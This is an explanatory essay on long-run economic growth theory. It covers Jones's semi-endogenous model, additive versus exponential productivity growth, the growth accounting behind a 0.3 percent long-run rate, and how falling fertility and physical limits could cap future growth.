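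Ando, Bessen and Wang, in *The rising returns to R&D*, find a different obstacle, faster obsolescence, in American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. A firm's research came to have a larger effect on its own output, but rivals' research also became more effective and reduced the value of the firm's earlier work faster, so the firm needed more new research just to maintain that value.

These explanations fit the slow growth of recent decades better than they fit the whole record. If β were 0, the tripling of research since 1977 should have tripled growth from ideas, and worsening markets would have had to cancel about two-thirds of that growth by the end of the period. For the twentyfold rise in research since the 1930s, they would have had to cancel far more. Jones cites an estimate that the allocation of resources in American manufacturing has worsened, but at least two-thirds of the measured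 change may come from errors in the data. The density of the best available chip also does not depend on which company gains market share.

Poor allocation could still account for part of the measured β of 3. Economists would then be overestimating how quickly ideas are getting harder to find, and better competition policy could recover some of the lost growth. But reform would have only a level effect, because the gains would end once the economy was using its ideas well.

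### Research spread over more products

Young, Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt, and Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson working together, all developed models in the late 1990s in which researchers spread out over ever more products. All of these models require β to be 0 within each product line.

Jones says that testing this assumption was one of the motives for the 2020 study. Chips are a nearly ideal test because they are a single line of improvement whose progress anyone can check. Research on chips increased 18-fold without accelerating that progress. Even the small β of 0.2 is inconsistent with the models, because it implies that a constant research team's progress would slow down. For corn and soybeans, progress would slow down very quickly.

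The evidence from individual firms is more mixed. It matters because the models could be defended as applying to firms, not to categories as broad as a crop or a chip. The 2020 study found that research productivity, measured by firm growth, fell at publicly traded firms, but Fort's broader sample shows no fall in patents per dollar. Fort's result gives the product-variety models some support. It doesn't establish the constant proportional improvement they require, because a steady flow of patents is also compatible with a β of 1. In Fort's data, a firm that doubles its research also gets much less than double the patents.

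If β is positive within each line, a growing variety of products can still raise incomes, but the growth rate again depends on population growth.

### Growth by constant amounts

All of these estimates treat a percentage as the natural unit of progress. Thomas Philippon argues that it is the wrong unit for TFP. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, compares two rules:

exponential: next year's TFP = this year's TFP × (1 + g)

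additive: next year's TFP = this year's TFP + b

Here g is a constant rate and b a constant amount. With American TFP set to 1 in 1947, Philippon estimates b at about 0.025, so TFP grows by 2.5 percent in the first year. By 1987 TFP has reached 2, and the same addition raises it by only 1.25 percent. By 2007 growth is down to 1 percent. The slowdown after the 1970s is puzzling if TFP is expected to grow exponentially, but it is consistent with a constant b.

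Philippon compared the two rules by repeatedly forecasting American TFP after 1947. The exponential forecasts used a running average of past percentage growth, while the additive forecasts used a running average of past increases in the level of TFP. Over 20 years, the additive forecasts were typically off by about 7 percent of average TFP, compared with 11 percent for the exponential ones.

Seventy years is a short period for distinguishing exponential from linear growth, so he also simulated 5,000 economies that grew exponentially. In only 2 percent of them, the additive rule beat the exponential one by as much as it had in the American data. The share was 4 percent among the simulated economies whose growth happened to slow.

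*Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) repeated the comparison with a more demanding method. It let both g and b drift over time, and used American data from 1890 to 2022, excluding the war years. Each model forecast the probability of each level of TFP ten years ahead, and the model that had given the actual level the higher probability gained weight. The evidence was inconclusive up to 1960, but by 2022 nearly all the weight was on the additive model, even when the exponential model had started with a large advantage.

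The additive model also did better in most of the 23 countries studied, where the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30 to 60 percent larger. Even in Taiwan, often described as a growth miracle, TFP rose almost linearly. Professional forecasters' long-run projections for the United States also follow the additive pattern. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' projections did too until 2017, when they became much more optimistic.

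Under the additive rule, the growth rate of TFP falls towards zero, even though TFP rises every year. Investment in machinery makes output per worker, and so living standards, rise by a larger amount each year, but their growth rate also falls towards zero. For growth to continue at a constant rate, b would have to keep increasing.

Historically, b has increased in jumps. Philippon finds one around 1930 in the United States, which he connects with the spread of electricity, and earlier ones around 1650 and 1830 in British income per person. In the American jump, the yearly addition to TFP rose from about 0.02 of the 1890 level before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950. Neither model could have predicted this. The additive rule is therefore a good guide to periods between jumps, but it can't predict when the next jump will come. Horii observes that sustaining growth this way over the very long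 run requires b to jump up exponentially.

The additive results don't contradict semi-endogenous theory as sharply as they contradict the exponential rule. Multiplying Jones's equation for the growth rate of ideas by A gives the yearly addition to the stock:

yearly addition = R^λ × A^(1−β)

If β is 1, the number of ideas added depends only on the number of researchers, not on the existing stock of ideas. Callum Jones and colleagues suggest that β is close to 1 for the economy as a whole. But with a β of 1, additions are constant only if research effort is constant, and recorded effort has risen enormously. If additions stay constant while effort rises, β must be above 1, so ideas have become harder to find in absolute as well as proportional terms. Jones and colleagues avoid this conclusion by setting aside the research data, which they consider too incomplete to rely on.

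Their test rejects a TFP path that curves upwards as strongly as an exponential, but they acknowledge that it could not reject models with a weaker curve, such as a semi-endogenous economy whose growth is gradually slowing towards a lower positive rate. It may take several more decades of data to distinguish that economy from one whose growth is heading for zero.

### Steady growth without exponential quantities

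Philippon doubts that productivity grows exponentially, but Horii accepts that measured income does and attributes this to a steady stream of new goods that get cheaper as they age. The theory also requires that very old goods account for only a limited share of spending.

Suppose that every good gets 5 percent cheaper each year for its first ten years, and that people spend the same total amount every year, nearly all of it on goods less than ten years old. The same money then buys about 5 percent more each year, so statisticians record annual growth of about 5 percent, even though no good has to become more than about 40 percent cheaper before newer ones replace it.

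Horii also cites the 2020 study as evidence against the older models of fully endogenous growth. In his theory, a fixed number of researchers cannot keep improving the same good by the same percentage forever, but measured growth does not depend on their doing so. If he is right, a β above 0 for chips or corn does not imply that GDP growth will fade when the number of researchers stops rising.

Total research effort in the United States rose twentyfold, but TFP grew no faster. Any theory in which constant effort can sustain constant measured growth has to explain this. In Jones's theory, new ideas became harder to find, which offset the extra effort. The theory also implies that growth will slow once research effort can no longer rise so fast.

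## How Jones arrives at 0.3 percent a year

Since 1950, research effort in the United States and other rich countries has grown much faster than their populations. Americans have also spent more years in school, and more of them have taken paid jobs. In semi-endogenous theory, each of these changes raises the level of income but not its long-run growth rate. Jones therefore uses growth accounting, which divides the growth of American income per person into its sources, to see how much would remain once the temporary ones are gone.

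### Where 2 percent growth came from

Jones adds machines, skills, jobs and the allocation of talent to the simple model:

income per person = (K/Y)^(α/(1 − α)) × h × ℓ × (1 − s) × M × A

Here K/Y is the capital stock relative to output, α is the share of income that goes to capital (about a third), h is the skill of the average worker, and ℓ is the fraction of the population with a job. Research intensity, s, is the fraction of workers who do research. M measures how well the economy uses its people and capital. It would equal 1 if no rearrangement of them could raise output, and is lower when, say, a talented chemist has to work as a typist. A is still the stock of ideas. Because the terms multiply one another, their contributions to growth add up.

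When better ideas raise output, firms invest some of the extra output in machines. Jones measures capital relative to output, as K/Y, so that the growth from those machines counts as a result of the ideas. K/Y has barely changed since 1950, so it contributes almost nothing to growth. The 1 − s term also contributes almost nothing, because researchers are such a small part of the workforce.

| Source | Points of growth per year | Where the number comes from |
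|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.5 | Measured rise in schooling, times an estimated return of 5 percent per year of school |
| Employment | 0.2 | Measured rise in the share of people with jobs |
| Better allocation of talent | 0.3 | Rough figure based on one study of discrimination |
| Research intensity | 0.7 | Whatever the other sources leave unexplained |
| Population | 0.3 | Assumed γ of 1/3, times assumed workforce growth of 1 percent |
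| Total | 2.0 | Measured growth of income per person |

Average schooling rose by slightly less than a year per decade during the twentieth century. If each year of schooling makes a worker 5 percent more productive, this added about 0.5 percentage points to annual growth. Some estimates put the return as high as 7 percent, which would raise education's contribution by nearly 0.2 points and leave that much less for the items below it in the table. The share of Americans with jobs rose from about 55 to 62 percent, mostly because women entered the workforce, which added another 0.2 points.

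Subtracting both from 2 percent leaves 1.3 percent for TFP. This is higher than the usual figure for American TFP growth because the usual measure excludes growth from the machines that firms buy as a result of new ideas. Jones converts the usual figure to his by dividing it by labour's share of income, about two-thirds.

TFP growth in turn comes from better allocation or new ideas. For allocation, Jones uses work he did with Chang-Tai Hsieh, Erik Hurst and Peter Klenow on the decline of discrimination against women and Black Americans. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60 percent in 2010. Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, graduated third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952, but the only private-sector job she could get was as a legal secretary. The four economists estimated that removing such barriers added 0.3 points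 a year to growth in output per worker between 1960 and 2010. Jones uses this number for the whole period, though he admits that it is very uncertain and that allocation within manufacturing may have got worse.

That leaves 1.0 point for ideas. Jones assumes that γ, the overall degree of increasing returns, is 1/3 and that the workforce grows 1 percent a year, so population growth accounts for 0.33 points. The remaining 0.67 must come from rising research intensity, which would have had to rise 2 percent a year (0.67 divided by γ). The 0.7 in the table is therefore this remainder, rounded, rather than a measurement of research.

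Earlier versions of the exercise did use counts of researchers. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) attributed 0.63 percentage points of the growth in output per hour between 1950 and 1993 to education, 0.97 to research intensity and 0.32 to the growing workforce of five rich countries. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones extended the period to 2007 and used a slower-growing official measure of workers' skills. They attributed 0.3 points to education, 1.2 to research intensity and 0.5 to population. Neither version allowed for better allocation of talent. The splits differ considerably, but population explains less than a quarter of growth in all three versions.

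Conventional growth accounting gives research a much smaller role, often about 0.2 points. According to Jones, this is mainly because many of those studies exclude federally funded research or assume that the value of past research wears off. In a rough check that avoids both choices, he multiplies what the United States spent on research (2 to 2.5 percent of GDP) by estimates of the yearly return to society (20 to 50 percent). This gives 0.4 to 1.25 points of growth, or 0.6 to 1.9 in Jones's units. The range includes the 1.0 point he later assigned to ideas, but it is too wide to give that figure much support.

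### Why only population growth lasts

Every other source in the table has a ceiling. People can't spend more than their whole lives in school, no more than 100 percent of them can have jobs, and no more than 100 percent of workers can do research. Once an economy allocates its people and capital as well as possible, M is 1 and cannot rise further. Population has no such built-in limit in the model. When everything else has levelled off, what remains is

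γn = 1/3 × 1 percent = 0.33 percent a year

The famous 0.3 percent is therefore just the last entry in the accounting, carried forward on its own.

Schooling is closest to its ceiling. Americans born in the 1880s spent about 7 years in school and those born in the 1970s almost 14, a far larger increase than the rise in life expectancy. In 2021 Jones wrote that high school and college graduation rates had been flat since the 1990s. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023), he was a little more cautious, writing that schooling had risen much more slowly among recent cohorts and had nearly stagnated. If it stays flat, education's half-point contribution to growth will disappear as the last of the less-educated generations retire.

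Research intensity, the share of the workforce that does research, is far from its limit. By the definition Jones used in 2002, it was less than 1 percent in the leading countries. It could keep rising for a long time, and the theory gives no date at which it must stop.

Growth can stay steady even when four-fifths of it comes from temporary sources. If research intensity rises by a similar percentage every year, each new burst of growth makes up for the fading of earlier ones. Jones calls this a constant growth path, to distinguish it from a path that the economy could follow forever. A century and a half of 2 percent growth is therefore compatible with a long-run rate of 0.3 percent, and we can infer little from the steadiness of the trend about which rate is sustainable.

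Temporary sources of growth have run out before without a slowdown. The economic historian Paul David found that much of America's growth in the nineteenth century came from a rising rate of investment in machines and buildings, which he called a "grand traverse". When that rise ended, schooling and research replaced it as sources of growth. Jones accepts that something similar could happen again.

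His projection also assumes that ideas will keep getting harder to find at the historical rate. Fernald and Jones point out that discoveries could instead become easier to make beyond some point, come in waves, or run out. Jones therefore projects 0.3 percent only if nothing dramatic happens, such as machines taking over research. In *One Cold Link*, a commentary on the paper, Holden Karnofsky similarly writes that the claims are not "empirical, settled science" but implications of what he believes are the leading simple models of growth.

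### What happens with other values of γ and n

Jones assumes γ because the accounting cannot reveal it. Ideas contributed about 1.0 point of growth, and in the model this equals

γ × (growth of research intensity + growth of the workforce)

With workforce growth at 1 percent, a γ of 1/3 fits if research intensity rose 2 percent a year, and a γ of 1/2 fits equally well if it rose 1 percent a year. The equation alone can't determine both γ and the growth of research intensity, and each combination implies a different future growth rate.

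| γ | Growth of research intensity needed to fit the past | Long-run growth if n is 1 percent | If n is 0.83 percent | If n is 0.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 percent | 0.20 percent | 0.17 percent | 0.10 percent |
| 1/3 | 2 percent | 0.33 percent | 0.28 percent | 0.17 percent |
| 0.5 | 1 percent | 0.50 percent | 0.42 percent | 0.25 percent |
| 0.89 | 0.1 percent | 0.89 percent | 0.74 percent | 0.45 percent |

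Good data on research would settle the value of γ, but official counts miss informal research, and nobody knows how much weight to give to research abroad. The unadjusted counts imply a low γ. The number of researchers in the five countries Jones studied in 2002 grew 4.8 percent a year, so if that produced 1.0 percentage point of growth, γ is about 0.2. His statistical estimates at the time ranged from 0.05 to about 1/3.

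Studies of migration give much higher values of γ. Michael Peters estimated 0.89 from the settlement of expelled Germans in West Germany after the Second World War, and work on European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920 gives 0.7 to 1.3. Jones suspects that these figures are too high for a whole economy, because a region that gains people may also draw activity away from other regions. Another difficulty is that with a γ of 0.89, research intensity would hardly have risen since 1950 (last row of the table), so nearly all of the recorded increase would not be real.

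Even then, long-run growth would be less than half of the 2 percent rate. If research intensity has not fallen, population growth can explain at most the full 1.0 percentage point from ideas, so long-run growth in this accounting is at most 1 percent a year. In a separate statistical study, *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, Kruse-Andersen (2023) used American data from 1953 to 2018 and found evidence against fully endogenous growth. An earlier version, with data to 2014, forecast that growth in output per worker would settle in a similar range, between zero and 1.1 percent.

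An n of 1 percent already looks high. Statistics Times' *World population*, using United Nations projections, gives world population growth of 0.83 percent in 2026, 0.5 percent by 2046, and a shrinking population by 2084. With γ at 1/3, the first two rates would support income growth of 0.28 and 0.17 percent a year.

### How fast growth would slow

If research intensity stopped rising, growth would not drop to γn at once. Let g be the current growth rate of ideas and g* its long-run rate, λn/β. From the equation for new ideas, g changes each year by a proportion

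β × (g* − g)

Growth falls quickly when it is far above its long-run rate, and when β is high. Solving this equation gives the number of years until half the gap has closed:

half-life = ln(1 + g₀/g* × (g*/g₀)²) / (β × g*)

Here g₀ is the starting growth rate. The bracket simplifies to 1 + g*/g₀, so the working form is

half-life = ln(1 + g*/g₀) / (β × g*)

Jones works out the half-life in years for a long-run rate of 1 percent:

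| β | Ideas start at 2 percent growth | Ideas start at 4 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 203 | 112 |
| 1 | 41 | 22 |
| 3 | 14 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 |

Jones's accounting implies different starting values. Ideas now contribute 1 percent a year to growth, and that contribution would fall toward 0.33 percent. β is about 3, the estimate for the whole American economy. The logarithm of 1.33 is 0.288 and β × g* is 0.01, so the half-life is about 29 years.

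If schooling, employment, allocation and research intensity all stopped improving today, growth in income per person would fall almost immediately from 2 percent to 1 percent, because the first three contribute 1.0 percentage point. Growth would then slow gradually, to 0.84 percent after 10 years, 0.56 percent after 50 and 0.44 percent after 100. After 50 years, income per person would be about 43 percent higher than today, compared with 169 percent higher if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

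The time growth takes to reach its long-run rate is less certain than the rate itself. If λ is 0.5, and β is therefore 1.5, long-run growth is still 0.33 percent a year, but the half-life doubles to about 58 years.

### Research employment since 2003

Research effort is already growing more slowly in rich countries. Jones reports that the number of American researchers grew 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, growth in the number of researchers fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. If the slowdown were permanent, long-run economic growth would fall in the same proportion, by roughly a third.

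Both rates are still far above population growth. With γ at 1/3, research that grows 2.8 percent a year can support about 0.9 points of income growth, nearly as much as ideas have contributed since 1950. So the OECD figures show the temporary sources of growth weakening, but the main decline toward 0.3 percent would begin only if research stopped outgrowing the population.

Productivity growth has slowed too. Jones found in 2023 that American TFP growth, on the usual measure, fell from 1.1 percent a year between 1990 and 2003 to 0.6 percent afterwards. The drop was even larger in manufacturing, where output is easiest to measure, though free online services that statisticians fail to count could explain some of the overall slowdown. Meanwhile, investment in research, software and entertainment had risen from about 1 percent of American GDP in the 1930s to more than 6 percent.

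More recent data show no sign that research intensity has peaked. Researchers rose from 0.8 to 1.1 percent of employment in the average OECD country between 2015 and 2024 (OECD 2026). That is about 3.5 percent a year, faster than the 2 percent Jones inferred for the past, although the published shares are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2.3 to 4.7 percent. But government research budgets fell by more than 5 percent after inflation in the nine countries with figures for 2025, and by 7.9 percent in the United States (OECD 2026).

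### Untapped research talent

Only one or two people in every thousand worldwide work in research, so the number of researchers could rise for decades even if the population did not. The largest pool of potential researchers is in countries that used to be too poor to contribute. China and India each have more people than the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, and Jones thinks that development could multiply the number of researchers worldwide by three or even seven. With γ at 1/3, that would eventually raise incomes by 44 or 91 percent. If half the gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth.

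China awarded almost no doctorates in science and engineering in 1978, but by 2010 it awarded 25 percent more than the United States, as Fernald and Jones note. The US National Science Board estimates in its 2026 report on American science and engineering that China overtook the United States in total research spending in 2024. Chinese research spending reached 2.8 percent of GDP in 2025, above the OECD average for the first time, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. When Jones adds China and Russia to the OECD figures, the slowdown in research employment growth almost disappears. Employment grew 3.2 percent a year before 2003 and 3.0 percent a year after. He doubts that all of the added research should count, because some Chinese research has served to catch up with existing technology.

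Women are another reserve of potential researchers. Jones cites an early version of a study by Jean-Félix Brouillette, which found that removing the barriers women face in research could raise American growth by up to 0.3 percentage points a year over a century. The current version, *The Lost Marie Curies and Foregone Economic Growth* (Brouillette 2025), estimates a smaller gain. Income per person would end up 14.2 percent higher, which is about 0.13 points a year even if the whole gain arrived within a century.

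Women made up 3 percent of American inventors in 1976 and 14 percent in 2023. Brouillette uses a growth model to compare three possible reasons for the gap between men and women. If employers underpaid women researchers, only the most talented women would stay in research, yet women's patent records are only slightly better than men's. Mothers in research work about 5 percent fewer hours than women without children, too small a difference to explain much. He attributes the rest of the gap to girls having little contact with inventors while growing up. That remainder could include other barriers the model leaves out, but his explanation fits research by Alexander Bell and colleagues, who found that children who grow up around inventors are more likely to become inventors.

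Some economists expect far more from opening up research careers. An article for the IMF (2025) suggests that giving the most able 1 percent equal opportunities regardless of family background could raise GDP growth by 55 percent, which would turn 2 percent growth into 3.1 percent. Elias Einiö, Josh Feng and Xavier Jaravel estimate that barriers facing women reduce growth by 1.4 percentage points a year. Brouillette attributes his more modest results partly to his semi-endogenous model, in which better use of talent has a level effect and the gains arrive slowly.

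If the population grows 1 percent a year and everything else stops improving, growth averages about 0.6 percent a year over the first century. Very roughly, adding Jones's estimate for the extra talent from China and India and Brouillette's for women would raise that average to between 0.9 and 1.1 percent, around half the rate Americans are used to.

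## Falling population and physical limits

Jones's figure of 0.3 percent a year assumes that the population keeps growing. If the population shrinks, the formula γn gives falling incomes, which cannot be right, because people do not forget what earlier generations discovered. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, finds that income per person would instead keep rising, but ever more slowly, and never pass a fixed ceiling. Robin Hanson and Holden Karnofsky argue that growth must end because the galaxy holds a finite amount of matter and energy.

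### The ceiling on ideas

Suppose the number of researchers falls at a constant rate η (eta) because the population does. If R₀ is the number today, the number t years from now is

R = R₀ × e^(−ηt)

Let g be the growth rate of ideas today and A₀ today's stock. Growth then slows for two reasons, the missing researchers and the increasing difficulty of research:

growth rate of A = g × e^(−ληt) × (A/A₀)^(−β)

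Adding up this growth over time gives the stock of ideas at any date:

A = A₀ × (1 + βg/(λη) × (1 − e^(−ληt)))^(1/β)

In the distant future e^(−ληt) shrinks to zero, which leaves the ceiling:

A₀ × (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

If β = 3, λ = 1, ideas initially grow by 1 percent a year and the population falls by 0.5 percent a year, then βg/(λη) is 0.03 divided by 0.005, or 6. The ceiling on the stock of ideas is the cube root of 1 + 6, or about 1.9 times today's stock. If σ is 1, income per person is also limited to about 1.9 times today's level.

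There is a ceiling because total future research is finite. A workforce that shrinks by 0.5 percent a year will do only as much research over its entire future as today's workforce would do in 200 years. With a constant population, the stock of ideas also reaches 1.9 times today's level after 200 years, but then keeps growing without limit, so Jones stresses the difference between a small population and a shrinking one.

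Even in Romer's model, where β is 0, a shrinking population brings growth to an end. The ceiling becomes A₀ × e^(g/η), which with the same numbers is e², or 7.4 times today's stock.

| Years from now | Population left | Ideas if β = 3 | Ideas if β = 0 | Ideas if β = 3 and population is constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78 percent | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 61 percent | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 37 percent | 1.7 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
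| 500 | 8 percent | 1.9 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Eventually | 0 | 1.9 | 7.4 | no limit |

Over the first century, ideas grow almost as much with the shrinking population as with the constant one. They take about 86 years to get halfway to the ceiling if β is 3, and about 250 years if β is 0. Jones gives nearly the same times, but lists them beside ceilings for a population that falls by 1 percent a year. With a 1 percent decline, the ceiling for a β of 3 drops to 1.6, and ideas get halfway there in about 49 years.

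A shrinking population would not leave a growing stock of spare machines for each person, because machines wear out by 3 to 5 percent a year or more and populations are unlikely to shrink much faster than 1 percent a year. Land lasts, so each person would have more of it, but Jones doubts that a single Robinson Crusoe with the whole Earth to herself would be extremely rich. The model is optimistic in assuming that no knowledge gets lost. Michael Kremer noted that Tasmania's technology declined over thousands of years of isolation, though he thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole.

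### Fertility and the population peak

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. The rate needed to keep a population stable is about 2.1 in rich countries and about 2.2 worldwide, where more children die young. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?* puts the world rate at about 2.25 in 2023, down from over five in the 1960s. African women still have 4.1 children on average, according to the research organisation PRB, but two-thirds of people live in countries where the rate is below two.

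The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80 percent probability that world population will peak this century, up from around 30 percent a decade earlier. In its central projection, population rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100.

That may be too high. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) estimate in *Terra Incognita* that world fertility has probably already dropped below replacement, which the UN doesn't expect for another two decades. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that they project a population peak of about 9 billion around 2056. Recent births support their lower projection. In 37 countries, parents had 9.3 percent fewer children than the UN had projected. Fertility in Singapore fell to 0.87 children per woman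 in 2025, and South Korea's is around 0.8 even after two years of increases.

If women have an average of 1.8 children and replacing the population takes 2.1, each generation is 14 percent smaller than the last. With 30 years between generations, the population shrinks by about 0.5 percent a year once its age structure has settled. The table shows the rates of decline for lower fertility rates and the resulting ceilings, again assuming that λ is 1 and ideas initially grow 1 percent a year.

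| Children per woman | Decline per year | Population halves in | Ceiling if β = 3 | Ceiling if β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 percent | 139 years | 1.9 | 7.4 |
| 1.55 | 1.0 percent | 69 years | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 | 1.6 percent | 43 years | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 1.0 | 2.5 percent | 28 years | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The example with a 0.5 percent decline is therefore mild. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect fertility of about 1 in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and 1.5 in northern Europe, and think only very religious societies will sustain even 1.8.

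### Hanson's innovation pause

Hanson reaches a similar conclusion without Jones's equations. In his Overcoming Bias post *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, he argues that the pace of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. If population decline shrinks the economy, innovation will slow and won't return to its old pace until the economy regains its old size, plausibly many centuries later.

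He adds an effect that Jones's model leaves out. In a growing market, firms profit from building expensive factories that make each unit cheaply. In a shrinking market, those fixed costs are spread over fewer customers, so firms would go back to methods that cost less to set up but more to run. They would also patch old, complicated systems instead of replacing them. Incomes could then level off well below Jones's ceiling, or even fall.

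In Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson estimates how much innovation is left. He assumes that the world economy doubles every 24 years for another 30 years and then shrinks forever. Even over an infinite future, a shrinking economy produces a finite total. Continued growth would have produced the same total in

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

years, where D is the old doubling time and H is the time the shrinking economy takes to halve. If H is 60 years, T is about 43. Adding the first 30 years gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. Halving times of 30 and 120 years give 58 and 92.

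The calculation treats the economy and the population as peaking together, which Hanson admits is a simplification. In Jones's model, income per person keeps rising for a while after the population starts to fall. If β is 3 and ideas are growing 1 percent a year when the population starts falling 0.5 percent a year, total output peaks about 27 years after the population does.

Hanson's post claims that innovation would "grind to a halt" in a world with fewer people. A reader objected that it would only slow down, and Hanson replied that each period's innovation becomes a vanishing fraction of everything already discovered. Both are right, since new ideas keep arriving while their effect on the growth rate shrinks toward zero. But the slowdown in the model is more gradual than the word "pause" suggests. In the same example, income per person is still growing by about 0.3 percent a year 50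 years after the decline begins, and by about 0.2 percent after 100.

Another reader asked why innovation per year should matter. If half as many people are alive during each stage of progress, but each stage lasts twice as long, the same number of life-years is lived at every level of income. On that view, a pause in innovation is not bad in itself. This objection is about values and does not change the forecast.

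### Ways to keep research going

The share of people who do research could rise as the population falls. With β at 3, keeping ideas growing at 1 percent a year takes 3 percent more researchers every year, so if the population falls by 0.5 percent a year, the research share has to rise by about 3.5 percent a year. Starting from roughly today's level of 1.5 people in a thousand worldwide, the share would reach 5 percent after about 100 years, which is imaginable, but after about 186 years everyone would have to do research. The average ability of researchers would also probably fall as more people joined them. If the share rose tenfold and stayed there, the ceiling on ideas would rise from 1.9 to 3.9 times today's level.

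Education works the same way. If schooling made every researcher twice as productive, the ceiling would rise from 1.9 to about 2.4. The ceiling would disappear only if skill grew forever at least as fast as the population shrinks, but a fixed number of years of schooling doesn't produce ever more skill.

Birth rates might recover, although *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) finds that the number of children women have over their lifetimes has not rebounded where it has fallen low. Government incentives can change annual birth rates a good deal, but they do so mainly by changing when people have children, with little effect on how many they end up having. Singapore has committed almost S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood in its 2026 budget year, but births have still dropped below 30,000 for the first time.

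Groups with large families could eventually raise average fertility. Jones mentions Israel's ultraorthodox community, whose fertility has exceeded seven children per woman in recent decades and whose children make up a growing share of the country's pupils. If their descendants kept having large families, world population would in time grow again. But we can't infer that they will from a few decades of one community's history.

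Jones also finds a reason to raise a low birth rate early. Parents in his model do not count the ideas their children may give everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for their own descendants. A government could correct this, but the longer the population shrinks, the smaller the flow of new ideas relative to the stock, and the less an additional child contributes through ideas. Eventually, even a planner who took those ideas into account would choose the same low birth rate as the parents, and the population would go on shrinking. This result depends on judging outcomes by the welfare of a family line, and Jones acknowledges that economists have no agreed way to count people who might never be born.

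The best evidence against the pessimists comes from research on automation. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) compared countries' 1950 birth rates with their growth from 1970 to 2020. One fewer birth per 100 people was associated with about 27 percent higher GDP per working-age adult, after controlling for initial income and the numbers of younger and older workers. Total GDP was no lower, though that estimate is uncertain by about 25 percent either way. Countries with lower birth rates also had faster TFP growth and more patents for labour-saving technology. The economists conclude that a shortage of young workers pushes firms to automate.

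They also used deaths in the Second World War to separate the effects of a population's size from those of its age. Military deaths, which fell mainly on young adults, predicted higher output per worker later on, whereas total war deaths predicted lower output. A scarcity of young workers may therefore speed up automation, but these results don't suggest that a smaller population is itself an advantage.

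These findings do not test Jones's model directly, because all the countries in the comparison could draw on discoveries from the rest of the world, whose population was growing throughout. A country short of young workers can buy or develop robots with the help of other countries' research, but if the whole world's population is shrinking, there is no outside research to draw on. To remove the ceiling, machines would have to replace the missing researchers as well as the factory workers.

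Estimates for single countries are reassuring over the next few decades. *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?* (Weil, 2026) includes the effect of population on technology and finds that low fertility would probably lower American living standards, but only slightly and after a long delay. A return to replacement fertility would make Americans poorer for several decades, since children need support long before they start work. The delay is compatible with Jones's model, in which most of the loss also comes late.

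### Multiplying output by the number of atoms

Even if the population kept growing, economic growth would eventually run into physical limits. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky starts from an analysis by Hanson and supposes that the world economy grows by 2 percent a year. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time without travelling faster than light, so each atom would have to support more than one economy the size of today's world economy.

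The years needed for any growth factor F are

years = ln F / ln(1 + growth rate)

For F = 10^70, the numerator is about 161. Dividing by ln 1.02 gives about 8,100 years, and dividing by ln 1.003 gives about 54,000.

In an earlier essay, which Vinding quotes in *The future of growth*, Hanson calculated that if total output doubled every fifteen years, it would grow by a factor of 10^200 in ten thousand years. At that pace, it would grow by a factor of 10^70 in about 3,500 years.

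Energy runs out sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation in which energy use grows 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold per century. Humanity would then need the sun's entire output within 1,400 years and that of every star in the galaxy within 2,500, if the average star is as bright as the sun. The table puts the limits on a common scale, assuming energy use grows in step with economic output.

| Limit | Growth factor | Years at 2 percent | Years at 0.3 percent |
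|---|---|---|---|
| All the sun's energy | 10^14 | 1,600 | 11,000 |
| All the galaxy's starlight | 10^25 | 2,900 | 19,000 |
| One world economy per atom in the solar system | 10^57 | 6,600 | 44,000 |
| One world economy per atom in the galaxy | 10^70 | 8,100 | 54,000 |

Jones's 0.3 percent refers to income per person, so the last column applies to total output only if the population is constant. If the population shrinks as in his model, total output peaks and then falls, and the economy never gets near any of these limits.

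### Whether value needs matter

Growth need not use more material. A novel can be better without using more paper, and a phone has replaced a camera, a map and a shelf of records. These savings postpone the physical limit on growth but don't remove it. If people learned to make everything with a thousandth of the matter, that would allow about 350 more years of growth at 2 percent a year.

For growth to continue after that, the value of each atom would have to rise by 2 percent a year indefinitely. Karnofsky illustrates this in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. Suppose that the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, that a person could have a whole year of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy were a person having that year. Growth of 2 percent would produce this much value in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky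 says 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) After another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be 20 billion times better.

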